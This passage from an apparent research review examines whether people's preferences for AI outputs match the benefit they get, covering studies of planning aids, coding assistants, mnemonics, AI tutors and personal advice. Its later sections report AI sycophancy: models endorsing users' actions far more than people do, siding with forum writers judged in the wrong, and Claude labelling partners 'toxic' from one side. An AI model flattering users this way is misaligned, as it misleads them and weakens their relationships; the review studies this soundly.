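Across maths and trivia combined, people's observed accuracy was 54%. If 70% of the labels are right, then 0.54 = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), where r is people's true ranking accuracy. The second term covers pairs in which the person and the label are both wrong, and so agree. Solving for r gives 60%.

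| Share of labels that are right | Score of a person who always picks the better plan | True accuracy implied by an observed 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 55% |
| 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% |

This calculation assumes that the errors in the labels are unrelated to the errors people make. The limited number of questions also adds uncertainty. With 300 pairs, an observed 54% is compatible with a range of about 48% to 59%. If 70% of the labels are right, the true accuracy could be between 45% and a little over 70%.

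The appendix doesn't establish how reliable the labels are. Balepur and colleagues ran their statistical model five times on the same data, and the runs agreed perfectly on which plan in each pair was more helpful. This shows only that the calculation is stable. A better test would split the participants into two halves, label the plans separately from each half's results, and count how often the labels match, but the appendix doesn't include one. It does show that a model fitted to the first 80% of each person's answers predicted the accuracy of the rest nearly as well. However, a model can do this by estimating how skilled each person is and how hard each question is, without identifying which of two plans is better.

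The agent's success matched the trivia labels 62.7% of the time. Unless the two share errors, they can't match more often than the labels are right, so this suggests that at least about 63% of the trivia labels are right, give or take eight points.

Balepur and colleagues also point out that the better plans in each pair had clearly higher success rates than the worse ones, but they used the same results to decide which plans were better. The real differences between the plans could therefore be much smaller than they look. If two identical plans each had a true success rate of 85% and eight users, sorting them this way would produce an average gap of about 14 points.

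The comparison between chosen and rejected plans avoids this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to label individual plans, but it can miss modestly good judgement. Suppose the better plan in each pair raises the success rate by 10 points. People who choose it 60% of the time would do only 2 points better on average with their chosen plans than with their rejected ones, because the losses in four pairs out of ten would cancel most of the gains in the other six. People who choose it 90% of the time would do 8 points better. With around 1,500 uses in each subject, the margin of error on this difference would be nearly 4 points, so the study could have detected the 8-point difference but not the 2-point one.

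The experiment is good evidence that people didn't reliably pick plans that made a large difference to them, but it can't distinguish guessing from being right 60% of the time.

The stakes were also fairly low, because even the less helpful plan was often useful. People who used either kind of plan usually did better than those who had chosen to write their own, although those who chose to write their own weren't a random group.

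### Programmers working with better and worse models

Differences in benefit are easier to measure when many people use each model and the models differ a lot in ability. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, an online code editor and 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could. The 17 tasks included solving interview-style puzzles, extending existing code, and working out how to transform one table of data into another. Programmers could test their code as they worked, and a task counted as complete if the code passed hidden tests.

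The researchers randomly assigned programmers to work without AI, with an autocomplete tool that suggests code as the user types, or with a chat window beside the editor. The AI tools used CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, or GPT-3.5. The researchers added a GPT-4o chat group after that model came out, so its members weren't part of the original random assignment. Each group had about 25 to 39 people. The researchers withheld the task descriptions from the models, because in real work an AI system often lacks an exact description of what the programmer is trying to do.

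Mozannar and colleagues measured how often people accepted autocomplete suggestions and copied code from chat replies. Companies can easily collect these figures and may treat them as signs of preference. Participants also rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10 afterwards, but they did not compare two answers side by side.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating |
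|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds faster | – | – | 6.9 |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Only GPT-3.5 produced a statistically significant reduction in that time, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished in the time allowed.

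CodeLlama-34b is the main case in which people's preferences didn't match their performance. Its chat users finished tasks about 23% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 39%. Yet people accepted its suggestions and copied its replies least often, and gave it the lowest rating. More than half of the comments on its autocomplete version complained that it didn't take enough account of the surrounding code or the task. Its chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller model. The delay irritated people but didn't noticeably slow their work.

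Mozannar and colleagues conclude that these signs of preference matched how helpful people thought the AI was, but not necessarily how well they performed. The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than this suggests. Among the three original models, GPT-3.5 came first in both speed and popularity. Only the two CodeLlama models swapped places, and with so few models, one swap is enough to remove a correlation. The differences between those two in accepted suggestions (p = 0.19) and in copying could easily be due to chance.

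Acceptance may also be a poor measure of preference, because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. When the researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later, they found that those from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were kept more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in speed. Whether programmers kept a suggestion was thus a better guide to performance than whether they first accepted it.

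Programmers also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they did about as well with either when the model was the same. They rated GPT-4o highest, but its users were not significantly faster than those using GPT-3.5 chat. A company that relied on ratings to choose between these products might pay for improvements that people enjoy but that don't save them time. That could still be worthwhile if its customers want a more enjoyable product.

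### Evidence from newer coding tools

More recent studies mostly test whether people can judge how much an AI tool helps them, which is easier than testing whether they can choose the better of two answers. In 2025, Becker and colleagues had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in large software projects. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that the developers estimated an AI coding tool had made them 20% more productive, when tasks had taken 19% longer with it. Becker and colleagues have since acknowledged flaws in the study, including selection bias. The developers gave these estimates after using the tool, but experience alone doesn't guarantee an accurate judgement, because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

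People can also be less enthusiastic about an AI tool than its results justify. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that productivity measures often improved while developers' assessments of the AI tended to be negative. Someone may work faster with a tool and still be annoyed by its mistakes.

*Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Overall, 86% were satisfied with it, though about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied although they reported saving over two hours. The Becker experiment gives reason to distrust engineers' own estimates of time saved, but the survey still shows that their satisfaction didn't simply reflect how much time they thought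 they saved.

In *TOM-SWE* (2025), by contrast, satisfaction with a coding agent correlated strongly (0.74) with whether it had solved the task. But a language model simulated the users, so this is weak evidence about people. The simulated users also rated some failed attempts highly, usually because the agent had asked sensible questions or made progress.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying choice. The researchers randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page with one of two tools based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

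The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When all the students had to add features with only the chatbot to help, those who had used the agent did not do much better. They started from better code, but the researchers' analysis suggests that their poor understanding of it roughly cancelled out that advantage.

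The students still preferred the agent. Even those who had worked with the chatbot gave an average of 3.9 out of 5 to the statement that they would prefer the agent for new tasks, compared with 2.7 for the same statement about the chatbot. They rated switching between the two slightly higher than using the agent, at 4.1.

Students who used the agent recognized that they understood their code less well, but said they valued its speed and ease. Nobody had told them they would have to answer questions about the code or extend it, so the agent was the more helpful tool for the task they were given. It was the worse choice only for students who also needed to understand the code. One student saw the chatbot's value for learning, but wondered why anyone would bother to learn these things when an AI could do the work.

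## Do people prefer the explanations that teach them?

People need a plan only until they have their answer, but a good explanation still helps them later, so it is even harder to judge while they are reading it. Most experiments have found little connection between what learners prefer and what they learn. However, several were too small to detect a modest connection, and in some trials of AI tutors, learners' opinions agreed with their test results.

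### Memory aids for difficult words

The year before the Planorama study, Balepur and colleagues ran a similar test with vocabulary in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024). They studied keyword mnemonics, which link a difficult word to a simpler one that sounds like it. A mnemonic for "benevolent", which means kind, might use "benefit" and describe a kind boss who gives employees benefits. The researchers trained the language model Llama 2 on 889 mnemonics written by users of a vocabulary website, and called the result SMART. It wrote two mnemonics for each of 1,000 words from the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school.

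Over three months, 45 students learned these words in a flashcard app. A student saw a word and typed its definition. If she got it wrong, the app showed her one of the two mnemonics, she rated it from 1 to 5, and the card went back into the pile. When she got a word right, the app showed her both mnemonics and asked which would help her learn best. It also recorded how many attempts she had needed. The mnemonic whose users needed fewer attempts on average was considered more effective, at least in the short term.

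The app collected 2,684 pieces of data: 1,693 choices, 389 ratings and 602 counts of attempts. The researchers then checked how often the three signals favoured the same mnemonic, leaving out ties.

| Signals compared | Agreement | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 |

The last figure, 24 matches out of 59 pairs, does not establish that students tended to choose the worse mnemonic. Guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The result is compatible with a true match rate from about 29% to 53%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

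The measure of learning was even noisier than the one in Planorama, with fewer than two students per mnemonic on average. If it identified the better mnemonic in 70% of pairs, then by the same calculation as for the plans, the students' choices could have been right at most a little under 60% of the time, but their ratings up to 80%.

Another weakness of the choices is that students made them just after showing that they knew the word. A student might have known it all along and been guessing which mnemonic would help somebody else, or she might have just learned it with one of the two. The ratings, however, came from students who had just got the word wrong and had seen only one mnemonic.

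The SMART researchers also compared each rating with the number of attempts the same student needed. If students could tell what would work for them, higher ratings would correlate strongly with fewer attempts. The correlation between ratings and attempts was −0.06, close to zero. This test is more convincing than the agreement rates because it doesn't require anyone to decide which mnemonic in a pair was better. But some words are harder than others and some students learn faster, which would partly hide any real connection.

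### One score from three signals

The SMART researchers didn't conclude that developers should ignore students' preferences. One mnemonic linked "obtuse" to "abuse" and suggested that people who suffer abuse may be slow to understand. A student objected that this was insensitive, and the mnemonic received the lowest rating and no votes. But the student who studied with it learned the word in one attempt. A model trained only to help people learn quickly might produce more mnemonics like this.

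They therefore combined the three signals. Their statistical model gives each mnemonic a hidden effectiveness, θ, between 0 and 1, and assumes that it influences votes, ratings and attempts. For votes, the model first converts each mnemonic's θ into a strength, s, also between 0 and 1. Then

P(a student votes for A) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + τ)

where τ determines how common ties are. A similar formula links θ to the chance of each rating from 1 to 5. For learning, the model converts θ into q, the chance of getting the word right on any one attempt:

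P(a student needs t attempts) = (1 − q)^(t − 1) × q

A student needs two attempts on average when q is 50%, and 1.25 when q is 80%. The model estimates the values of θ that best fit all three kinds of data together. The researchers treated the mnemonic with the higher θ in each pair as the better one, and trained SMART directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model.

Votes alone gave a winner in 348 pairs. The combined score gave a winner in another 117 pairs where the vote was tied and 12 that had no usable vote.

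However, the formulas allow learning to count for little. The model also estimates how strongly θ affects q, and it can make that effect very small if the attempts don't fit the votes. Votes made up 63% of the data, so θ would then mostly reflect popularity. This seems to be roughly what happened, since the combined score nearly always picked the same winner as the votes in pairs where at least three students had voted and one mnemonic had won.

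GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the mnemonics from the model trained on the combined score in 28% of cases and those from a model trained on votes in 18%, with ties in the rest. When both models were trained on the same pairs, the difference disappeared (19% and 21%), so the improvement probably came from having more pairs. The researchers didn't test whether students learned words faster with the new mnemonics.

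### Empty explanations of chess moves

Another way to test learners' judgement is to give some of them an explanation that contains no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, did this with two chess tactics: the fork, in which a piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

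People recruited online practised on up to ten chess puzzles, and a program recommended the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also got a "placebic" explanation, named after the placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group got the recommendation with an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help. The researchers wrote the explanations, so the results are about people's judgement rather than any particular AI model.

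They scored each puzzle by how few moves and how little time it took:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

| Explanations | Average practice score | Average test score | People in the test analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 20 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 25 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 25 |

Each puzzle required two correct moves. Someone who found both in 30 seconds would score 0.129, and someone who took 48 seconds would score 0.102. On the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but its lead over the group without explanations could be due to chance.

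The survey afterwards didn't reflect this difference. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504), their satisfaction with the program (p = 0.851) or their ratings of how well it had explained its moves (p = 0.213). If anything, the actionable group rated the program's explanations slightly lower.

Shymanski and colleagues' data don't support their strong conclusion that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation, whatever its quality. With only about 30 people in each group, the survey would often have missed differences smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Each person also saw only one kind of explanation. Someone who saw "This move is the most advantageous" next to the sentence about the fork might well have noticed which one was uninformative.

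The performance result is also limited because it describes only the more successful test attempts. The researchers left out 163 of the 371 attempts because people hadn't finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They kept about the same share of attempts in each group, so the exclusions probably didn't create the difference.

The placebic group had the best average score in practice and the worst in the test. A learner who judged the explanations by how well practice was going would have been misled. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding about AI from Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which students with unrestricted AI help did better on mathematics practice problems but worse afterwards without it.

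### Explanations of an AI system's advice

Before chatbots were common, researchers had found similar mismatches in explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system recommends something. In an experiment from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time.

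The advice came with one of two kinds of explanation. One kind, which the researchers called inductive, showed four similar meals and left people to draw the conclusion. The other kind was deductive and listed the main ingredients the system had supposedly recognized. The 65 people in this part of the experiment answered 12 questions with each kind, so they could compare the two from experience.

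Most participants (63%) preferred the lists of ingredients to the example meals, and 68% found the lists more helpful. When the advice was correct, people did about equally well with either. When it was wrong, they got 63% of answers right with the example meals and 48% with the lists. For example, if the system had confused churros with sweet potato fries, seeing the photographs side by side could reveal the mistake.

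This is often an example of people preferring the worse explanation, but overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. The averages work out at about 74% with the examples and 73% with the lists, because the advice was usually right and people did slightly better with the lists in those cases. If we take these small differences at face value, the lists would be the better choice with any system that was right more than about 83% of the time:

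advantage of examples = 0.15 × (share of wrong advice) − 0.03 × (share of right advice)

Whether these people preferred the less useful explanation therefore depends on how often the system is wrong, and on how much a mistake matters.

Their preferences also changed with the task. Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict what the system would say instead of judging the meals themselves. Of these, 62% preferred the example meals, although people predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. The researchers suspect that people who had to study the explanations liked the ones that took less effort, while people making their own decisions could go along with the advice. A developer who asked people to evaluate explanations carefully might therefore learn little about what they would prefer in ordinary use.

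*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) also found, in a study of 200 people, that adding explanations to a system that classified the sentiment of texts changed how predictable people felt it was, but not how accurately they predicted its answers. People who found the system more predictable did tend to predict it better, but those who trusted it more tended to predict it less accurately. Asking about something specific, such as predictability, may therefore be more useful than asking for a general impression, such as trust.

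Preference and performance sometimes go together. Schuff and colleagues cite Nielsen and Levy's meta-analysis of older software research, which found that the two were positively correlated overall. There were exceptions; for example, people preferred a slower way of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower.

### The feeling of learning

Education researchers have compared what students learn with what they think they have learned. The best-known experiment, by Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), compared ordinary lectures with active classes, in which students work on the material themselves. As Schuff and colleagues recount, the students in active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues concluded that students mistook the extra effort of active classes for a sign that they weren't learning. If they are right, learners will also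 tend to prefer AI explanations that leave them less to work out themselves.

Students misjudge study methods as well as classes. The SMART paper cites McCabe (2011) and Yan and colleagues (2016), who found that students couldn't predict which strategies would help them most. For example, students have to choose whether to practise one kind of problem at a time or mix several kinds.

Students don't always feel that they learn less from active teaching. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomized trial in which students felt they learned more in the active sessions. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, by contrast, 67.5% of students in active classes agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes. This was a survey of existing classes,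 so other differences between them could explain the gap.

The medical students had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that advanced learners may be better at judging their own progress. The students' answers may also just reflect that they enjoyed themselves more, since the four questions that measured the feeling of learning also covered enjoyment and the quality of the instructor.

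*Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge and Confidence* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two ways of teaching statistics in a small study. Some groups of students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, while others heard about the experiment and analysed data that the teachers supplied. Among the 39 students who completed the questionnaire, those in the active version had more knowledge and confidence, but they did not give better evaluations or report greater satisfaction. A teacher would therefore have seen some sign of the benefit by asking students about their confidence, but not by asking about their satisfaction.

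### Trials of AI tutors

In the largest recent trial, the answer also depended on how the question was asked. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied maths, data analysis and related subjects. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as simulated clients for students to interview and tutors that asked questions before giving answers. The researchers randomly chose which classes got their tools immediately and which waited a term.

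On exams taken without AI, students in the classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. But their course evaluations didn't improve. The estimated change in satisfaction was −0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.10.

In a separate survey that asked about the AI directly, the students' opinions matched the exam results. For every student who thought the AI tools had made the course worse, 16 thought they had improved it. But only 41% of the students who had used the tools answered, and they hadn't taken the same course without AI. Those who liked the tools also rated the whole course higher, so some of their enthusiasm may have had little to do with the AI. The opinions and exam results were also compared only as averages, so we can't tell whether the students who praised the tools had learned more from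 them than the others had.

*AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin and Yu, 2025) is a randomized trial comparing a human teacher, an online course with a chatbot, and an AI agent that gave lectures and answered questions. Students who felt more in control of their learning tended to do better on the final test. But feeling in control isn't the same as judging that the teaching is good, and capable students might both feel more in control and score higher under any teacher.

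When students rate a piece of AI feedback, they may be rating how engaged they were with it. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), measures of students' engagement with the feedback predicted whether they called it highly helpful, but most measures of its teaching quality had little or no consistent connection with their ratings. Students did seem to notice some improvement in the tutor, since the odds of a high rating were about 21% lower for a basic tutor than for a later one designed around students' misconceptions. However, the two tutors served different students in different years.

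Experts who compare teaching materials don't necessarily pick the tutor that teaches best either. In summer 2026, Northcutt and colleagues ran the StudentBench study, which the company Handshake AI funded. They randomly assigned 2,383 students to an hour with a human tutor, an hour with an AI tutor such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, or a control group that watched unrelated videos. The students took tests modelled on the GRE before and after. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than the control group, and about as much as those with human tutors.

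51 expert tutors compared pairs of lesson plans and practice problems from different AI models. They clearly preferred some models, particularly the Claude Opus models. Their preferences had some basis, since on the maths section students disputed fewer of the answers to practice problems from the models the experts preferred. But the researchers couldn't detect any difference in how much students learned from 12 of the AI tutors (p = 0.755). Opus 4.8 on its extra-high reasoning setting had the largest average gain, at 16.0 points, while the newer Opus 5 came tenth with 12.6.

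Each tutor taught only about 160 sessions, so the study could easily have missed a 3-point difference between two tutors, which would be half of what AI tutoring added over no tutoring. The experts also judged only the written materials, not the hour of conversation that followed. In maths sessions, students whose tutor replied faster wrote more messages, and students who wrote more solved more practice problems. Northcutt and colleagues suspect faster replies helped some low-ranked models teach well, although the faster of the 12 tutors didn't produce larger gains overall.

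## Can people tell which personal advice is good for them?

The main studies of AI advice measure how people rate it, whether they act on it and, in one large trial, how they feel a few weeks later. They don't ask people to choose between two answers and then measure which one helped more, as Balepur and colleagues did with plans. That is harder to measure for personal advice. An exam can show what a student learned from an AI tutor, but advice about whether to leave a job may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out.

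In that trial, most people followed the advice they got about a personal problem, but they ended up no better off than people who had chatted about their hobbies. When the researchers asked, they didn't claim to be better off. Other studies suggest that people rate advice more highly when it supports their side, and that some regret acting on it.

### Why advice has no answer key

Good personal advice depends on who is asking, unlike the answer to a maths problem. Whether someone should move in with her ailing father depends on what she values, what she can afford and how well they get on, and a chatbot has only the information she gives it. Advice about a quarrel also affects somebody who isn't in the conversation. The advice that pleases the user may differ from what is good for her, and both may differ from what is fair to the other person.

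Even professionals have trouble agreeing on the narrower question of whether advice is harmful. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), licensed clinicians, career coaches and family or relationship counsellors graded AI-written advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), using written criteria for each field. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the field, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To get a usable standard, the researchers discarded the grades of the least consistent professionals and dropped the answers on which the others still disagreed.

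The delay between advice and its effects also makes it hard to tell whether the advice helped. A week after the conversation, someone may not have acted on it yet. A year later, illness, a pay rise or a new partner may have affected their life far more than the advice did. Random assignment balances these influences between groups, but only a large trial can detect a small effect of the advice.

Some researchers avoid the wait by asking people with relevant experience to predict which advice will help. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal et al., 2026) used 50 requests for help with self-discipline from a Reddit forum. The raters were people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. For each request, they compared two popular forum replies with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which was which.

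Both models ranked above the most popular human reply, and their lead grew when raters considered long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness. The older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Small changes in the question also changed the order of the models, so a developer who asks raters only which advice is better may get a different ranking from one who asks which will help in the long run.

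But none of these raters followed the advice, so their predictions of long-term benefit are still preference judgements, even if better informed than most. Users also don't necessarily want the kind of help that such raters favour. Kumar and colleagues found that the models could give structured, coach-like guidance, but many of the 148 undergraduates they surveyed would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot than with a coach-like one.

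### A trial with real problems

Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, for their July 2025 trial. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood, health, sleep, work and social life. They each chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about that topic, and then talked to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

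The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, people discussed their problem with GPT-4o, whose instructions varied in three ways:

- They either emphasized safety or contained only minimal safety guidance.
- They asked for either specific actions or general advice.
- They either included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers or left them out.

These three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest, which let the researchers separate the effect of discussing a problem from the lift people may get from any friendly conversation. The hobby group also got some advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange.

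A second AI model, trained on the professionals' grades, checked every reply. If it flagged one as potentially harmful, GPT-4o had to write another before the participant saw anything. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these. The trial therefore tested mostly harmless advice about everyday problems, rather than the crises reported in the news.

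About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later, with similar shares from every group.

| Measure | People who discussed a problem, compared with the hobby group |
|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6%, against 59.5% |
| Well-being just after the conversation | 0.09 lower (95% interval: 0.15 to 0.03 lower) |
| Well-being at follow-up | 0.02 lower (95% interval: 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher) |
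| How far the advice had made them feel better, at follow-up | No detectable difference |

The well-being score combines ten questionnaires into one number, and the researchers measured how much each person's score changed from its starting point. Researchers usually scale such scores so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference between people. If Luettgau and colleagues did this, any average advantage of personal advice over hobby chat at follow-up was probably smaller than 0.04 standard deviations, which is tiny.

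Luettgau and colleagues think the hobby conversations briefly lifted people's mood, so the groups that discussed a problem could have scored lower just after the conversation without feeling worse than when they arrived. Discussing a problem also doesn't seem to have seriously harmed a minority whose results were lost in the averages. On short screening tests for depression and anxiety, about 6–8% of people in each group got noticeably worse, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

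### What people did with the advice, and what they said about it

Participants' later ratings of the advice matched its measured effect, but their readiness to act on it did not. Three-quarters of them followed the advice, although it did no more for their well-being than a chat about hobbies. When the researchers asked at follow-up, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", people who had discussed a problem answered no more positively than the hobby group.

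More than 60% of people followed even the advice with high or very high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the stakes from how consequential the action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. They conclude that users don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, and that developers need to provide the safeguards.

People may have been a little more cautious than this suggests. The best estimate was that they were slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, although the uncertainty interval just included no change. The severity of the problem mattered more. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems and least likely when they rated their problem as very severe, though 62% of that group still followed it. Also, following high-stakes advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and the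 filter had removed the replies most likely to do harm.

People's stated intentions straight after the conversation best predicted whether they followed the advice. They were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was didn't improve the prediction once their intentions were known. The model's overall sycophancy didn't predict it either, but in an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more. People influence how a chatbot talks to them, so this doesn't show that the flattery persuaded them.

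People who said they had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved by 0.11 units more. But the difference in ratings was just as large in the hobby group, and the difference in well-being was, if anything, larger (0.17), so these results are not good evidence that the advice works for those who take it. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better three weeks later, and they may credit the chatbot for the effects of their own motivation.

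The match between later ratings and outcomes is also weak evidence of good judgement, because neither differed between the groups. People who answered politely, whatever had happened to them, would have produced the same match. A better test compares two kinds of advice that differ in how much they help, such as GPT-4o's advice with and without personal details. When GPT-4o had these details, more people followed its advice (77.7%, against 73.6% without them), those who followed it rated it as slightly more valuable, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 units higher. The other two changes to the instructions had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

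In the only comparison where one kind of advice did people more good than another, they also acted on it more and valued it more. This is evidence that people can tell which advice is good for them, but the differences are small, and even the personalized advice improved well-being no more than talking about hobbies did.

The trial had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so it can't show whether a conversation with GPT-4o is better than nothing. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice when they hadn't, because they thought they should have. A general well-being score could also miss a specific benefit. Someone who rewrites her CV on a chatbot's advice may have benefited a lot but not know it three weeks later, because no employer has replied yet.

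### Advice that takes the user's side

People who describe a conflict to a chatbot may want to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the chatbot tells them so. They use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive approval of the user's actions or character, as opposed to agreement with a false statement of fact.

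The researchers first tested 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

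Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four conflicts from the forum. They read an AI-written reply that either approved of what they had done or, like the forum, said they were in the wrong. The approving replies were based on answers from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering.

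In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. Each participant talked to only one version.

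Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. Willingness to repair was the average of three answers about whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
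|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also had more trust in the approving adviser's ability and integrity. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

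In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Those told that an AI had written it rated it lower in quality and trusted it less, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much, so their distrust didn't protect them. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

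For the imagined conflicts, we can judge the replies against the forum's verdict. People gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted it, which is fairly direct evidence that they preferred worse advice, if the forum was right.

Ratings of advice about people's own conflicts are harder to interpret, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes and nobody established who had been at fault. One version of GPT-4o approved of the person's behavior and the other disapproved, regardless of what the person had done. Someone who had done nothing wrong was better served by the approving version and was right to rate it higher.

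The experiments also didn't measure benefit directly. Nobody checked whether participants later apologized or whether apologizing improved the relationship, and some relationships may not be worth repairing. The experiments also had no neutral adviser for comparison, because people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people less willing to apologize and how much came from disapproval making them more willing.

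People clearly preferred approval, but not overwhelmingly. In the live conversations, the approving version scored about 9% higher for quality, which implies an average of around 5 out of 7 for the version that treated people's behaviour as unjustified throughout. Nobody saw both versions, so we can't tell from these ratings how often people would choose the flattering answer over the other one. In the votes Prolific collected, flattery won only some of the time.

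### Ratings before and after the consequences

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a record of how users rate real conversations, including some in which the user comes back to say what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this record to study what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

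A conversation log rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly looked for conversations in which such an outcome was possible, for example because Claude confirmed a doubtful belief or made a personal decision for the user. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations.

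In some conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner at every step and seemed to send its messages word for word. In others, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side.

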